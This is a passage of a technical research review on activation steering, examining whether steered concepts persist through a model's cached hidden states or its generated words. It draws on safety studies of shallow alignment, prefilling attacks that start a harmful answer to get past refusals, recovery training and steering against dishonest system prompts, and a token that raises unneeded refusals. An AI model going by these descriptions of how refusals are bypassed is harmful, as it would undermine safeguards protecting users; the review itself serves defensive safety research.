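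Each edited state stays in the cache, so the edits could build up and damage the rest of the answer. To test this, the study ran 789 steered answers to hard questions (1.93 million tokens in total) through the model twice, with the same text each time. One run repeated the edits at their original positions, and the other had no edits. The study then compared the probability of each token in the two runs.

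About 1% of the tokens came directly after an edited paragraph break, and for these the median ratio between the two probabilities was 793. The edits could affect all the other tokens only through the cache, and for those tokens the median ratio was 1.00. Of the ratios for those tokens, 99.1% lay between 0.8 and 1.2, and only 30 out of 1.9 million were above 10.

These numbers are also evidence that the text carries the effect. The word after an edited break was typically one that the unsteered model would almost never have chosen there. Yet once the word was there, a model with a clean cache assigned nearly the same probabilities to what followed as the model with the edited cache, so the continuation depended on the word and hardly at all on the stored states. If the same is true on GSM8K, nearly all of the shortening came from the words that the edits produced directly and the text that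 followed from them. But the method edits every new paragraph break, so it does not show how long one such word would keep the model from checking its work.

Looking at the typical token may also miss a hidden-state effect. The 0.9% of ratios outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2 amount to about 17,000 tokens, or 22 per answer, and a solution can depend on a few decisions. Small changes can also add up. A constant ratio of 1.004 would round to 1.00, but over 500 tokens it would make the whole passage more than seven times as probable, though nothing in the results suggests that the changes were this consistent. The test shows that the edited cache rarely had much effect on the probability of the next word, but it doesn't rule out an effect on some answers.

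### Why the two results differ

The experiments have little in common apart from holding the words fixed.

| | Berg and Kaiser | *VERS* |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 8 to 32 billion parameters | 1.7 billion |
| Edited layer | Middle of the model | About 70% of the way up |
| Edited tokens | All tokens in half of the turns | About 1% of tokens |
| Length of the vector, relative to a hidden state | 0.15 to 0.70 | 1 |
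| Measure | Preference between two names | Probability of each written token |

The number of edited tokens is probably a large part of the explanation. According to the attention formula for exchanging many weak edits for a strong one, a head's output changes roughly in proportion to the strength of the edit times the share of attention on the edited tokens. If every token received equal attention, this product would be 0.15 for an edit of strength 0.3 on half the tokens, and 0.01 for an edit of strength 1 on 1% of them. The zone experiment would then change a head's output fifteen times as much, even though each of its edits is weaker. Real attention is far from equal, so these numbers only indicate the scale.

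The choice of layer has an effect in the same direction. An edit changes the keys and values only in the layers above it, which are about half of the model's layers in the zone experiment but less than a third in the maths experiment.

The result also depends on what the researchers measured. To answer the question about zones, the model has to compare two names in the steered text, so it has to use that text. Because the zone is chosen at random, other influences balance out on average, and even a moderate effect is detectable. In a maths solution, by contrast, the last few words often make the next token nearly certain, and few tokens depend on what the model stored at a paragraph break 300 tokens earlier.

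Other results from Berg and Kaiser fit this explanation. When they rewrote the visits so that a person called Maya made them, steering her visits moved the model's own choice about as much as steering the model's visits did, with ratios of 1.08, 1.01 and 0.99 in the three models tested. In another version, steering also shifted the models' predictions about Sam, who had visited neither zone. The altered states seem to act as information about the zone that the model uses at later tokens when the zone is relevant. If so, a stored edit could have little influence on most of an answer and a strong influence at the one point where it is relevant.

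Model size is harder to judge. The effect appeared in the 8-billion-parameter Llama but was not robust in Qwen3-32B, so it does not simply grow with size. However, no model in the zone experiment was as small as 1.7 billion parameters. Training may matter more. Berg and Kaiser gave the same conversations and the same vector to four training stages of OLMo. Both channels were weak in the base model, which had learned only to predict text. They grew mainly during direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The direction barely changed, with cosine similarities above 0.995 between the stages. A model's cache can therefore hold an altered state that the model has not learned to act on.

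Opening-only steering is much closer to the maths experiment in the number of tokens it edits. Five edited tokens are 1.25% of a 400-token context and a smaller share of a longer one. However, the edits fall in different places. The final prompt token comes directly after the request and might well receive more attention than an ordinary paragraph break, but neither experiment measured this.

### Edits that build up over a conversation

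*Improving Activation Steering*, the project page for the 2026 paper *Prompt–Activation Duality*, describes a problem called KV-cache contamination. Under standard steering, the cache keeps the edited states from every reply, and the model reuses them in all later turns. Replies become less coherent from turn to turn, even when a single reply looks good. This decline suggests that the edited states in the cache have some effect on later replies.

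In tests that gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct various personas, coherence fell by an average of 18.6 with standard steering. The researchers' alternative method takes its steering signal from what a system prompt contributes to attention, and applies it only at some tokens. With this method, coherence fell by only 1.9. At the tenth turn, the intended trait appeared at a rate of 93.1%, compared with 78.0% under standard steering. Prompting alone was also stable, so the length of the conversation cannot explain the decline.

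It is less certain that the cache caused the loss of coherence. Over ten turns the model also reads its own steered replies, and if these become slightly less coherent, the next reply has worse text to continue from. Prompting would not produce such text, so its stability is consistent with both explanations. To separate them, the cache could be rebuilt after each turn by processing the conversation again without steering. If coherence recovered, the stored states would be the cause, and if it did not, the text would be.

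The maths experiments found no such build-up within one answer. In a test on 120 questions with edits at every paragraph break, steering removed 99% to 100% of the paragraphs that began with doubt, from the first paragraph to the fiftieth. Repetition fell during the steered answers, and paragraph length stayed about the same. *VERS* suggests that the edits may not accumulate because they affect few tokens.

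The same reasoning is also a reason to steer only the opening of each reply in a conversation. If a reply has 200 tokens and steering covers five of them, 2.5% of the reply's cache entries come directly from edited states, compared with 100% when every token is steered. Many of the other entries still change slightly, because later tokens attend to the edited ones. A short edit should therefore reduce contamination, but neither study tested short edits over many turns, so these figures don't show whether it would remove the problem.

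### A four-way test for the opening

Neither the zone experiment nor the maths experiment edits only the start of an answer. Berg and Kaiser also cite Sauers and colleagues (2026), who found that brief steering can leave emotion-related traces in a model's activations that are detectable hundreds of tokens later. The timing of that steering is closer to steering only the opening. But words can rebuild a steered state, so such a trace is evidence of an effect through the cache only if the words in between are the same with and without steering.

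A direct test would combine two kinds of opening words with two kinds of cache:

| | Clean cache | Edited cache |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered opening words | Ordinary answer | Same words, processed with the edit |
| Steered opening words | Clean re-reading | Ordinary opening-only steering |

The researcher would first let the model write, say, five opening tokens with steering and five without. The model would then process the unsteered opening with the edit applied at the usual positions, which gives an edited cache with unsteered words. It would also process the steered opening with no edit, which gives a clean cache with steered words and is the same as prefilling the answer with those words. In all four cases the model would continue without steering. A judge would score only the continuation, because the opening "Sorry" could otherwise count as evidence that the effect had lasted.

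Suppose the continuation shows the concept at these rates:

| | Clean cache | Edited cache |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered opening words | 5% | 15% |
| Steered opening words | 60% | 85% |

With a clean cache, the steered words add 55 percentage points. The edited cache adds 10 points after unsteered words and 25 after steered ones, but its effect in log odds is almost the same in both cases (1.21 and 1.33). The extra 15 points come mostly from the percentage scale, on which a given change in log odds has more effect near 50% than near 0% or 100%. The equation of Bigelow and colleagues, in which steering and evidence add in log odds, would predict this pattern. Researchers should therefore report both scales before claiming that the words and the cache strengthen each other.

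Together, Berg and Kaiser's two designs form a four-way test for whole passages, because they compare an edited cache with a clean one under both steered and unsteered words. Their two estimates of the hidden-state effect differ only slightly, so the effects of the words and the cache were mostly additive in log odds. None of the experiments described here makes the same comparison for an edit limited to the opening.

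Such a test would still not fully separate the two channels. If an edited cache changes the tenth word of an answer, that word becomes part of the text and influences everything after it. The score for the continuation then counts this influence as a hidden-state effect, although it is carried mostly by the text. To measure how long the cache itself matters, a researcher could hold longer passages fixed, perhaps 5, 50 and 500 tokens, and compare the next-word probabilities under the two caches at each length. An effect that disappears by 50 tokens would mean that the cache helps start the answer and the text carries the concept after that. Repeating the comparison with random vectors of equal norm would show how much of the difference comes from disturbing the cache in any way.

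### What the delayed format effect suggests

The cache might matter most in Zhu and Zhu's format experiment, where a short edit influenced the final line after a long solution. The text alone could carry the format only if the first few words were good evidence about the last line, as "Sorry" is for a refusal. But solutions that end in a box and solutions that end in plain text can both begin "To solve this problem, we". Unless the edit made the model state the format or write the mathematics in a noticeably different style, such an opening has a likelihood ratio close to 1 for the format, and the odds calculation predicts hardly any effect.

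An altered cache entry could work more directly. The edit reproduces, at the final prompt token, the change that a format instruction causes there, so at the end of its solution the model can attend to this entry much as it would attend to an instruction in the prompt. In the zone experiment, stored states similarly influenced a later decision about the thing they were attached to. The results of *VERS* do not rule this out, because averaging over a long solution would hide an effect limited to the few tokens that decide the format.

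The text could still be responsible in a less obvious way. An edited cache might change the solution early on, for example by making the model write fewer formulas in LaTeX, the notation used for the box. By the end, the text would contain hundreds of tokens in plain notation. Each would be weak evidence for a plain final line, but together they would make one more likely, even with a clean cache.

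To tell these explanations apart, one could take the solutions that the model wrote after a short edit, cut each one just before the final line, and have the model re-read and finish it without steering. If the intended format disappears, the cache was carrying it, but if the format stays, it was in the words of the solution, and we would still need to find out which words.

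## Evidence from safety research on the first words of a reply

Chat models usually refuse dangerous requests, and their refusals tend to open with the same few words. In many experiments, safety researchers write the first words of a reply themselves and let the model continue, which is called prefilling. Prefilling involves no editing of hidden states, so it tests the effect of the text alone.

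### Where safety training changes a model

The central finding comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They compared aligned models, which have had training to refuse harmful requests, with the base models from which developers made them. They paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers from another model and had both versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B read the same text. At each position k they computed the KL divergence between the two predictions for the next token:

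Dₖ = KL( p_aligned(· | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) ‖ p_base(· | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) )

The aligned and base models diverged much more at the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer had begun, the aligned model predicted the next tokens much as the base model did. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment. In the extreme case, training could reduce the probability of a harmful answer's first token to zero and leave the probability of each later token, given the preceding ones, at one. The whole answer would then have probability zero, although the model would behave exactly as before from the second token onward. Prefilling attacks exploit this dependence on the first tokens.

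Divergence could fall partly because text becomes easier to predict as it goes on, which leaves two models less room to differ. But the low values were not inevitable, because when Qi and colleagues later retrained one of the aligned models, its divergence from the base model was much higher at later tokens of the same answers.

### A refusal opening in a model without safety training

Qi and colleagues also gave the base models the start of a refusal and let them continue. GPT-4 judged whether the output was harmful.

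| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base, harmful | Gemma-7B base, harmful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The likelihood ratio of a real opening follows from these figures. For the Llama model, "I apologize" multiplies the odds of a harmless answer by about 13, and "I apologize, but I cannot" multiplies them by about 100. For Gemma, the ratios are about 36 and 580. The words "but I cannot" therefore add strong evidence, as expected, since an apology can also come before a helpful answer.

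The base models must have learned from ordinary writing that text that begins as a refusal usually continues as one. This is some of the clearest evidence that text can carry a concept without help from the cache. However, the measure counts only harmful outputs, so a continuation that rambles or changes the subject counts as a success even if it is not a refusal.

### Why training concentrates on the opening

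Qi and colleagues suggest that the training data and rewards are responsible. Human writers do not normally begin a harmful answer and then refuse, so the training examples rarely show this. Reinforcement learning scores replies that the model itself generates. If these replies nearly always open with a refusal, the model almost never gets partway into a harmful answer, so training rarely penalizes it for continuing one.

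Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add an explanation based on the size of the training updates. When a model trains on a written refusal, the push on each correct token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. A token at 5% therefore gets a push 95 times as large as a token at 99%. If the base model can already finish a refusal once it has begun, nearly all the learning happens at the first few words. Their theorem states that if the base model gives every later token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its predictions at those positions is below C·√(2ε), where C limits how fast the scores can change.

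To test the assumption, Lyu and colleagues measured how the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B predicted 256 refusals and 256 harmful answers. For both kinds of text, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first positions and then stabilised around 0.5. At that level the push is still 0.5, so the theorem explains the direction of the effect better than its size. Lyu and colleagues describe the data as a "soft" version of their assumption, and point out that 0.5 is high for open-ended text, where the same thing can be said in many ways. The most important result for opening-only steering is that the probability rises for both refusals and harmful answers, because the base model comes to favour whichever kind of answer has begun.

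However, the words that determine whether a reply is safe need not come first. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model trained to assess a request before answering it. The model's divergence from its unaligned version was spread over the assessment, peaked near the token that states the decision, and then gradually disappeared. Overwriting the decision made some safe replies unsafe and some unsafe replies safe. The most important tokens were wherever training had placed the decision, so an edit limited to the first few tokens of such a model might end before reaching them.

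### Training a model to recover

As a remedy, Qi and colleagues trained the model to switch from a harmful answer to a refusal, which ordinary training data does not show. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 "safety recovery examples", each containing a harmful request, the first k tokens of a harmful answer, and then a refusal. In half of the training cases k was zero, and in the other half it was a random number from 1 to 100. They mixed in ordinary requests with the model's original answers to preserve its other abilities.

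When the reply began with five tokens of a harmful answer, the original model continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases and the retrained model in 2.8%. With 40 tokens, the rates were 57.0% and 4.5%. Retraining lowered the model's win rate on AlpacaEval only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

In the odds calculation, this training lowers g(o), the share of answers that keep to the concept after the opening o. The influence of an opening therefore depends on how the model was trained. It can also differ by direction, since recovery examples train a model to abandon harmful openings but not refusals. A short edit toward safety could then last while an equally strong edit toward harm fades.

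### Words from outside and words chosen under steering

Prefilling uses the same opening for every request, whereas a steered model generates an opening to suit each prompt, and some of these openings may be much weaker evidence of the concept. Prefilling a well-chosen phrase can therefore overstate what steering will achieve through the text it produces.

Models also process their own text differently from text written by other models. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) measured the entropy of a model's predictions, which is zero when the model is certain of the next token and 0.69 when it is evenly split between two. They gave each of five chat models its own answers to 20 questions and the other models' answers to the same questions. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers. The difference was near zero in models of about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1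 to 0.4 at about 70 billion. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B did not show this difference.

Surprise seems to be part of the explanation. The models internally represent how unlikely the latest token was under their own earlier predictions, and G. and Lindsey found that changing this signal changes the entropy of what follows. When a request is open-ended, the topic of a chat model's reply is also largely set before the first word, and a prefilled opening on another topic raises the entropy.

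A word generated under steering was likely under the steered prediction, so it should cause little surprise when the model processes it. When the same word is prefilled or re-read without steering, it follows an unsteered prediction that may have given it almost no probability. Higher entropy leaves more room for the answer to drift when words are sampled at random. Prefilling may therefore understate how well a steered opening holds in large models, although none of these studies tested persistence after steering.

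*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that earlier hidden states can change how Claude Opus 4.1 treats a word inserted into its reply. The researchers inserted an unlikely word and asked the model whether it was intentional. The model normally called it an accident. When they added a vector for that word to the hidden states before the word appeared, the model more often said that it had meant to write it. Adding the vector afterwards did not have this effect. Opening-only steering also edits the hidden states before the word appears, so its cache can contain earlier states that support the word, unlike the cache after a plain prefill. However, the experiment measured what the model reported, and a model might continue from a word in the same way whether or not it reports having intended it.

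### The first token in reasoning models

A reasoning model's first generated token belongs to its chain of thought, not its reply. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared each of three DeepSeek-R1-Distill reasoning models (7, 8 and 14 billion parameters) with an ordinary chat model from the same family.

To find refusal directions, they switched off attention heads linked to refusal in the chat model and recorded how the hidden states changed at each layer. They then measured how far the hidden states of both models pointed along these directions at successive tokens:

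Sₜ = (1/L) · Σ hₗ,ₜ · vₗ

Here L is the number of layers and vₗ is the refusal direction at layer l. The two models' values were partly aligned while the models read a harmful request. At the first generated token, the chat model's value stayed high and the reasoning model's dropped. Relative to the typical size of the values, the gap between them widened by 189% in the 8-billion-parameter pair, 100% in the 14-billion pair and 20% in the 7-billion pair.

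Yang and colleagues then intervened at the start of the reasoning, either by prefilling a phrase about safety or by adding the refusal directions only at the first generated token. The table shows the share of harmful answers on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests.

| Intervention | 7B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 37.4% |
| The word "Safety" | 20.1% | 4.5% |
| Five-token phrase | 15.7% | 7.4% |
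| Eight-token phrase | 24.6% | 10.5% |
| Refusal directions, one token | 15.0% | 7.4% |

This is unusually close to a direct comparison of prefilling and opening-only steering, and the two worked about equally well. It does not show how much of the steering effect comes through the text and how much through the cache. According to the paper's notation, the edit is applied at the first output token, so it can change only the words after that token. The edit was also more elaborate than ordinary steering, because it covered every layer and a small trained network set its strength from the current hidden state.

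The usual first words help explain why one word can have such a large effect. Most replies to harmful requests began with "Okay" or "Alright", even when the model eventually refused, so those words have a likelihood ratio close to 1. "Safety" is a rare and informative first word. Longer phrases did not consistently help, probably because the added words ("Let's think about") have little to do with safety.

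The drop in the refusal signal is less convincing as the full cause of unsafe answers. The 7-billion-parameter model had by far the smallest drop but gave more harmful answers than the 8-billion-parameter model, whose signal also dropped noticeably on harmless requests. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) used a linear probe and found that many poorly aligned reasoning models instead kept a strong refusal signal throughout their thinking and lost it at the last tokens before the answer. Both drops may exist, since the studies used different measures, but the first would call for edits at the start of the reasoning and the second for edits at the end.

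Yang and colleagues also trained a single artificial token, called SafeToken, to place at the end of the prompt. It lowered the share of harmful replies to 4.8% in the 7-billion-parameter model and 2.2% in the 8-billion-parameter model. A token trained the same way but placed at the beginning of the prompt gave 64.9% and 41.9%, worse than no token. The better results at the end are consistent with Prefix Steering, where edits at the final prompt token succeeded. However, the end token also raised errors on a test of unnecessary refusals, from 13.2% to 37.2% in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 5.2% to 11.6% in the other. It was also less effective against prompts designed to get around safety training.

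A somewhat longer intervention worked in reasoning models that also accept images. In *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) used a second model to score each reasoning step and inserted "Wait, think safely" when the score fell below a threshold. In three models, allowing this correction in only the first one to three steps was enough for most of the reduction in harmful answers. The phrase needed to mention safety, since alternatives such as "Wait, think again" failed. Drawing up to 20 candidate steps without the phrase and keeping the safest also failed, because safe continuations were too rare. The method changes only the text, so it supports the text channel. But a reasoning step can contain many tokens, so three steps are a much longer opening than the five tokens of Prefix Steering.

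### First in time and first in position

The first words an ordinary language model generates are also the first words of its reply. This need not be true of a diffusion language model, which starts with a row of blanks, predicts words for all of them at once, and fills in some at each step, in any order. It can choose a word near the end of its reply before writing the beginning.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Positions*, used this to test whether a refusal matters because the model writes it early or because it appears at the start of the reply. Before generation began, they placed "I'm sorry, I can't help you." at different points in a 128-token reply. The table gives the share of harmful replies from the base versions of two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream.

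| Position of the refusal | LLaDA base | Dream base |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal placed | 86.3% | 66.5% |
| Start | 7.7% | 10.9% |
| One eighth of the way | 16.6% | 24.6% |
| One quarter | 35.1% | 35.8% |
| Half | 35.5% | 48.6% |
| Three quarters | 41.9% | 60.4% |

The refusal was present from the first step in every case, so the model generated all the other words conditioned on it. In LLaDA, the refusal halved the share of harmful replies even when it was placed three quarters of the way through. In both models, it was far more effective at the start. An opening's influence therefore comes partly from its position in the reply, and not only from later words depending on earlier ones. This is likely because a refusal at the start applies to the whole reply, whereas one near the end can follow paragraphs of other content.

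Wang and colleagues also tested the effect of timing by fixing a single refusal word at a chosen step, if the model already ranked that word first at some position. In the base models, the benefit was greatest at the earliest steps and largely disappeared after step 8. In the models' own refusals, "sorry" and "can't" also appeared mainly in the first 8% of steps and near the start of the reply.

In LLaDA's aligned version, 98% of unsafe replies contained a refusal signal at some step, but the model turned it into words in only 4.1%, compared with 98% of safe replies. This favours the text channel, because a tendency inside the model had little effect on the outcome unless it became part of the text. However, the comparison is only a correlation, and the signals in unsafe replies were also weaker and shorter-lived.

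### Safety signals deep in an answer

Recovery training becomes less effective as the harmful part of a reply gets longer. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested chat models on replies that already contained long harmful passages. Ordinary models almost never switched to a refusal. Models with recovery training did better, but their refusal rate fell steadily, to about 40% after 500 tokens.

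The information needed for a refusal was still present. Zhang and colleagues inserted the fixed tokens that open the model's turn (the header) again in the middle of an answer and trained a linear classifier on the hidden states of these inserted tokens. The classifier separated harmful from harmless answers with more than 99.5% accuracy on held-out conversations. When used as a safeguard, it remained nearly perfect up to 2,500 tokens into an answer. The hidden state of the latest ordinary token was consistently less predictive.

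The same tokens can also change what the model writes. In one version of the method, a program pauses generation at regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens, inserts the header and lets the model write up to 20 tokens on a side branch. If those tokens contain a refusal, the program ends the answer with it. Otherwise, it discards the branch and continues the answer. Most well-aligned models refused more than 95% of the time at every depth tested.

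Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how models learn to refuse. Refusals repeatedly follow the header in training, so the header tokens come to encode evidence of harm from everything before them. Prefix Steering makes its first edit at the final prompt token, which in a chat model usually belongs to this header. The edit may therefore be effective there partly because training has made that position important in determining the kind of reply. If so, repeating a short edit at a re-inserted header might renew a concept without steering every token, but these experiments did not test this because they inserted tokens without adding vectors.

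### Protect the opening or correct throughout

Researchers have drawn opposite lessons from shallow alignment. One is to concentrate protection on the first tokens, where the model starts to either refuse or comply. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, found that all the refusals they collected from Llama-2-7B-Chat on 50 harmful requests began with "I". Their method draws the first token of every reply from the first tokens of a model's own refusals, then lets generation proceed normally. They report much less harmful output across four models, with little loss of usefulness. Almost any answer can begin with "I", so the model can still reply normally to a harmless question. After a harmful request, "I" may still be good evidence of a refusal if the model's compliant answers usually begin in other ways.

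Fine-tuning a chat model on new data can make it answer harmful requests it used to refuse, even if the data are harmless. Qi and colleagues changed the fine-tuning objective to keep predictions for the first five tokens close to the original model's, with a much weaker limit on later tokens. After ordinary fine-tuning on a summarisation dataset, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 23.4% of harmful requests, compared with 3.2% under the new objective. The summarisation scores were nearly the same, at 51.7 with ordinary fine-tuning and 50.1 with the new objective.

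Safety research also shows that a good opening does not protect the rest of the answer. Lyu and colleagues found that even a long refusal does not reliably prevent a harmful continuation if harmful words enter the reply later. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) cites shallow alignment as a reason to steer throughout generation. It tests this approach on Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B, using system prompts that tell the models to be dishonest or dismissive.

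Two of their methods leave a token alone if its hidden state already looks aligned. A classifier supplies a direction v and a threshold m. For each token, the program computes the projection ρ = h·v, where v has length one, and acts only if ρ is below m. One method then moves the projection to a fixed target. The other reflects it across the threshold:

h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)·v

The more misaligned a token is, the larger its correction. With m = 1 and α = 1, a token at −3 moves to 5, while a borderline token at 0.9 moves only to 1.1.

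On Llama, the fixed-target method, the reflecting method and ordinary constant steering all substantially restored honesty and compassion. Constant steering lowered all three measures of general ability and produced the most repetition over conversations of five or ten turns. The reflecting method preserved ability best and produced the least repetition. Moving tokens to a fixed target did nearly as well, but steering toward honesty this way reduced Llama's ability because many tokens in ordinary text also fell near or below the threshold. On MASK, a separate honesty test, the fixed-target method raised Llama's score from 53.6% to 81.2%, and the reflecting method raised it to 75.5%.

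These results show that continuous correction can work without the usual damage. They do not show that the later corrections were necessary, because the main experiments include no condition in which steering stops after the opening. Shallow alignment does not show this either. It describes how training changed the model's predictions on harmful text, and the base models that continued a refusal safely had no protection on later tokens.

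The differences between the tasks give a stronger reason for continuous correction. A refusal, as in the safety task for Prefix Steering, is largely one decision. In the honesty conversations, the model had several failures to hide and a simulated user asked about a different one in each turn, so the model could tell a new lie every turn. The hostile system prompt also stayed in the context throughout. In Bigelow and colleagues' equation, such a prompt lowers the starting log odds, so after a short edit the honest words already written would have to outweigh the instruction by themselves. A simple way to check whether they do is to use the selective methods and count how many tokens still fall below the threshold after the first few corrections have taken effect.

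## Evidence that models can leave the course their opening set

A model that has begun a refusal usually finishes it, but models also abandon what they have started. Some stop in the middle of an answer, write that they have made a mistake and begin again. Others work toward one result for many sentences and then reach a different one. Both limit how much of the later text a few steered words can determine.

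### Models that return to the question

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models 38 everyday questions, such as how to organise a closet, while steering them toward unrelated subjects. They added the direction of a single sparse-autoencoder feature, such as one for culinary terms, at every generated token. They call a model's recovery from this steering "endogenous steering resistance".

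The researchers tested Llama-3.3-70B, Llama-3.1-8B and the Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. They calibrated the steering strength for each feature so that a model's first attempt would score about 30 out of 100 on average. Weak steering hardly changed the answers, and very strong steering produced nonsense.

Another model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, divided each response into attempts, with a new one beginning wherever the steered model explicitly started over, as in "Wait, that's not right". It scored each attempt from 0 to 100 for answering the question and avoiding the steered topic. A response counted as a recovery if its last attempt scored higher than its first.

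In one example, Llama-3.3-70B had to explain how to calculate a probability while a feature for body positions was active. It wrote about standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability. The first attempt scored 0 and the second scored 75. The second attempt still contained a stray reference to Snell's law, a law of optics.

When steered, Llama-3.3-70B restarted its answer in 7.4% of 4,877 responses and recovered in 3.8%. The other four models restarted in at most 1.2% of responses and recovered in fewer than 1%. Without steering, none of 7,892 responses contained a restart, so the restarts were a reaction to steering or to the text it produced. With vectors made from Wikipedia articles, Llama-3.3-70B recovered in 3.6% of responses, close to the rate with autoencoder features.

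These rates leave out cases where a model drifts back to the question without announcing it. McKenzie and colleagues built a second judge to find these cases but did not rely on it, because a human gave an average of only 3.3 out of 10 to responses that the judge had rated 8 or more. The rates can also overstate recovery, since they count any rise in the score, however small.

### The words are enough to trigger a correction

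A model might restart its answer because it detects the disturbance in its hidden states, or because it has just written a paragraph about the wrong subject. To separate these explanations, McKenzie and colleagues took the beginnings of off-topic answers that Llama-3.3-70B had written under steering and prefilled them as the start of a new answer. They then let the model continue with steering off, so that it processed the off-topic text without the disturbance.

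| Condition | Answers | Share that started again |
|---|---|---|
| First 500 characters prefilled | 200 | 7.0% |
| First 1,100 characters | 192 | 13.5% |
| First 1,500 characters | 177 | 11.3% |
| First 2,000 characters | 109 | 11.9% |
| Steered throughout, same questions | – | 2–3% |

The unsteered model corrected itself more often than the steered one, so self-correction does not require detecting steering. About 95% of the unsteered model's corrections improved the answer, compared with about 50% of the steered model's.

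This result only partly supports the text channel, because the words clearly affected what came next but in these cases led the model away from the concept they expressed. This is compatible with the odds calculation, since a paragraph about cooking after a question about closets is good evidence of a mistake.

The comparison also suggests that constant steering can hold the model to a topic it would otherwise abandon, which the text alone cannot do. If so, an irrelevant concept should survive less often after steering only the first tokens than under constant steering. However, the steered runs had both continuing edits and an edited cache, so it is unclear which of the two suppressed the corrections.

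About nine in ten prefilled answers contained no explicit restart, and the study does not establish how many of those returned to the question without saying so. Even the shortest prefix, 500 characters, is about a hundred tokens of English, so steering only five tokens may leave the model much less off-topic text to react to.

### Staying on topic while steering continues

After a steered model corrects itself, the vector is still added at every token, but the model's new, relevant words might be enough to keep it on topic. McKenzie and colleagues tested this on 447 recoveries by Llama-3.3-70B, comparing three conditions, all with steering active. In the first, the model answered with no prefix. In the second, it continued from relevant text written by an unsteered model and equal in length to the text that followed the original correction. The third was the text that the model had written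 after correcting itself.

| Condition, all under steering | Average relevance score |
|---|---|
| No prefix | 8.7 |
| Relevant prefix of matched length | 30.4 |
| The model's own text after its correction | 54.5 |

The relevant prefix raised the score by about 22 points even though the vector was pushing toward another subject. This supports the claim that text carries a concept forward, and the conditions were harder than in opening-only steering.

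But the model's own text after a correction scored about 46 points above the baseline, so a matched amount of relevant text accounts for only about half of the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the corrective wording may influence later text more than ordinary relevant text does, or that the act of correction may activate internal mechanisms that resist the steering. Switching off 26 features associated with self-correction lowered the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, while switching off comparable random features did not lower it. This is consistent with an internal mechanism, although that mechanism could be responding to the corrective wording.

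Part of the gap may come from how the researchers chose the cases. They included each recovery because its last attempt had improved, but they did not select the continuations of the matched prefixes for improvement. The unexplained half is therefore weak evidence for a hidden-state channel. A better test would give the model its own corrective text again, clean the cache, and sample new continuations under the same steering.

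### Would a model correct its own politeness?

Developers who steer only the opening usually choose a concept that suits the request, but McKenzie and colleagues steered throughout the response and chose concepts that did not fit. For each question, they excluded the 100 features most active in ordinary answers to it. They also excluded features with abstract labels, including most features for conversational style, because models have trouble recognising that kind of steering as abnormal.

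Politeness would probably have failed this filter. A polite explanation of how to fold a sheet still answers the question, so nothing in the question or the text prompts the model to start again. The result therefore transfers poorly to politeness. A polite opening is more likely to fade gradually into a neutral tone, which the study can't reliably measure.

This evidence applies better to concepts that conflict with the prompt, such as courtesy under a system prompt that demands rudeness, or refusal of a harmless question. It may also apply to harmful openings, because hidden states deep in a harmful answer still distinguish it from a harmless one. The prompt can also make corrections more common. When McKenzie and colleagues added an instruction to stop and return to the subject after any digression, Llama-3.3-70B's recovery rate rose from 3.8% to 14.8%.

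The models that Zhu and Zhu used to test short edits had at most 32 billion parameters, so they may rarely correct themselves explicitly. It is unclear how well size predicts self-correction, though, because the comparison included only one large model, and models trained to reason often correct themselves without steering.

### Finding where an answer becomes fixed

Resampling measures how firmly an unedited answer is set at each point. A researcher cuts a finished answer after some word, has the model write many new endings, and records the share with each outcome. This share is the g(o) of the odds calculation, where the opening o is all the text before the cut. Repeating this with later cuts shows how g changes as the answer grows.

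Under random sampling, g has no built-in tendency to rise or fall. Averaged over the possible next words, its value after the next word equals its value now. The figure therefore already takes later reversals into account, and it limits how common they can be:

chance that g ever falls to 50% or below ≤ 2 · (1 − g)

If 95% of the continuations after an opening show the concept, the chance is at most 10%. If 60% do, it is at most 80%, so the outcome may still change.

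In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) resampled answers from GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old. At each token of an answer, they considered up to ten alternatives with a probability of at least 5%, sampled 30 continuations from each, and weighted the results by probability. They then used a statistical model to find tokens where the distribution of outcomes changed abruptly.

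One question required the model to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. Continuations from each of the first 33 tokens most often gave the correct answer, Robin Tunney. At token 34, in its first reasoning step, the model instead named Mia Sara, who was born on June 19, 1967, and almost all continuations from there gave her as the answer. A later step contained another false statement, that she had appeared in the film in question, but the outcome was already settled.

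The outcome of a physics question stayed uncertain much longer. The model set up an equation for an acceleration that works out to 8.9 m/s², the correct option. When it began to write the number, it gave the digit 9 a probability of 54% and the digit 8 a probability of 29%. It wrote "a = 9.8", and from then on the wrong answer was nearly certain.

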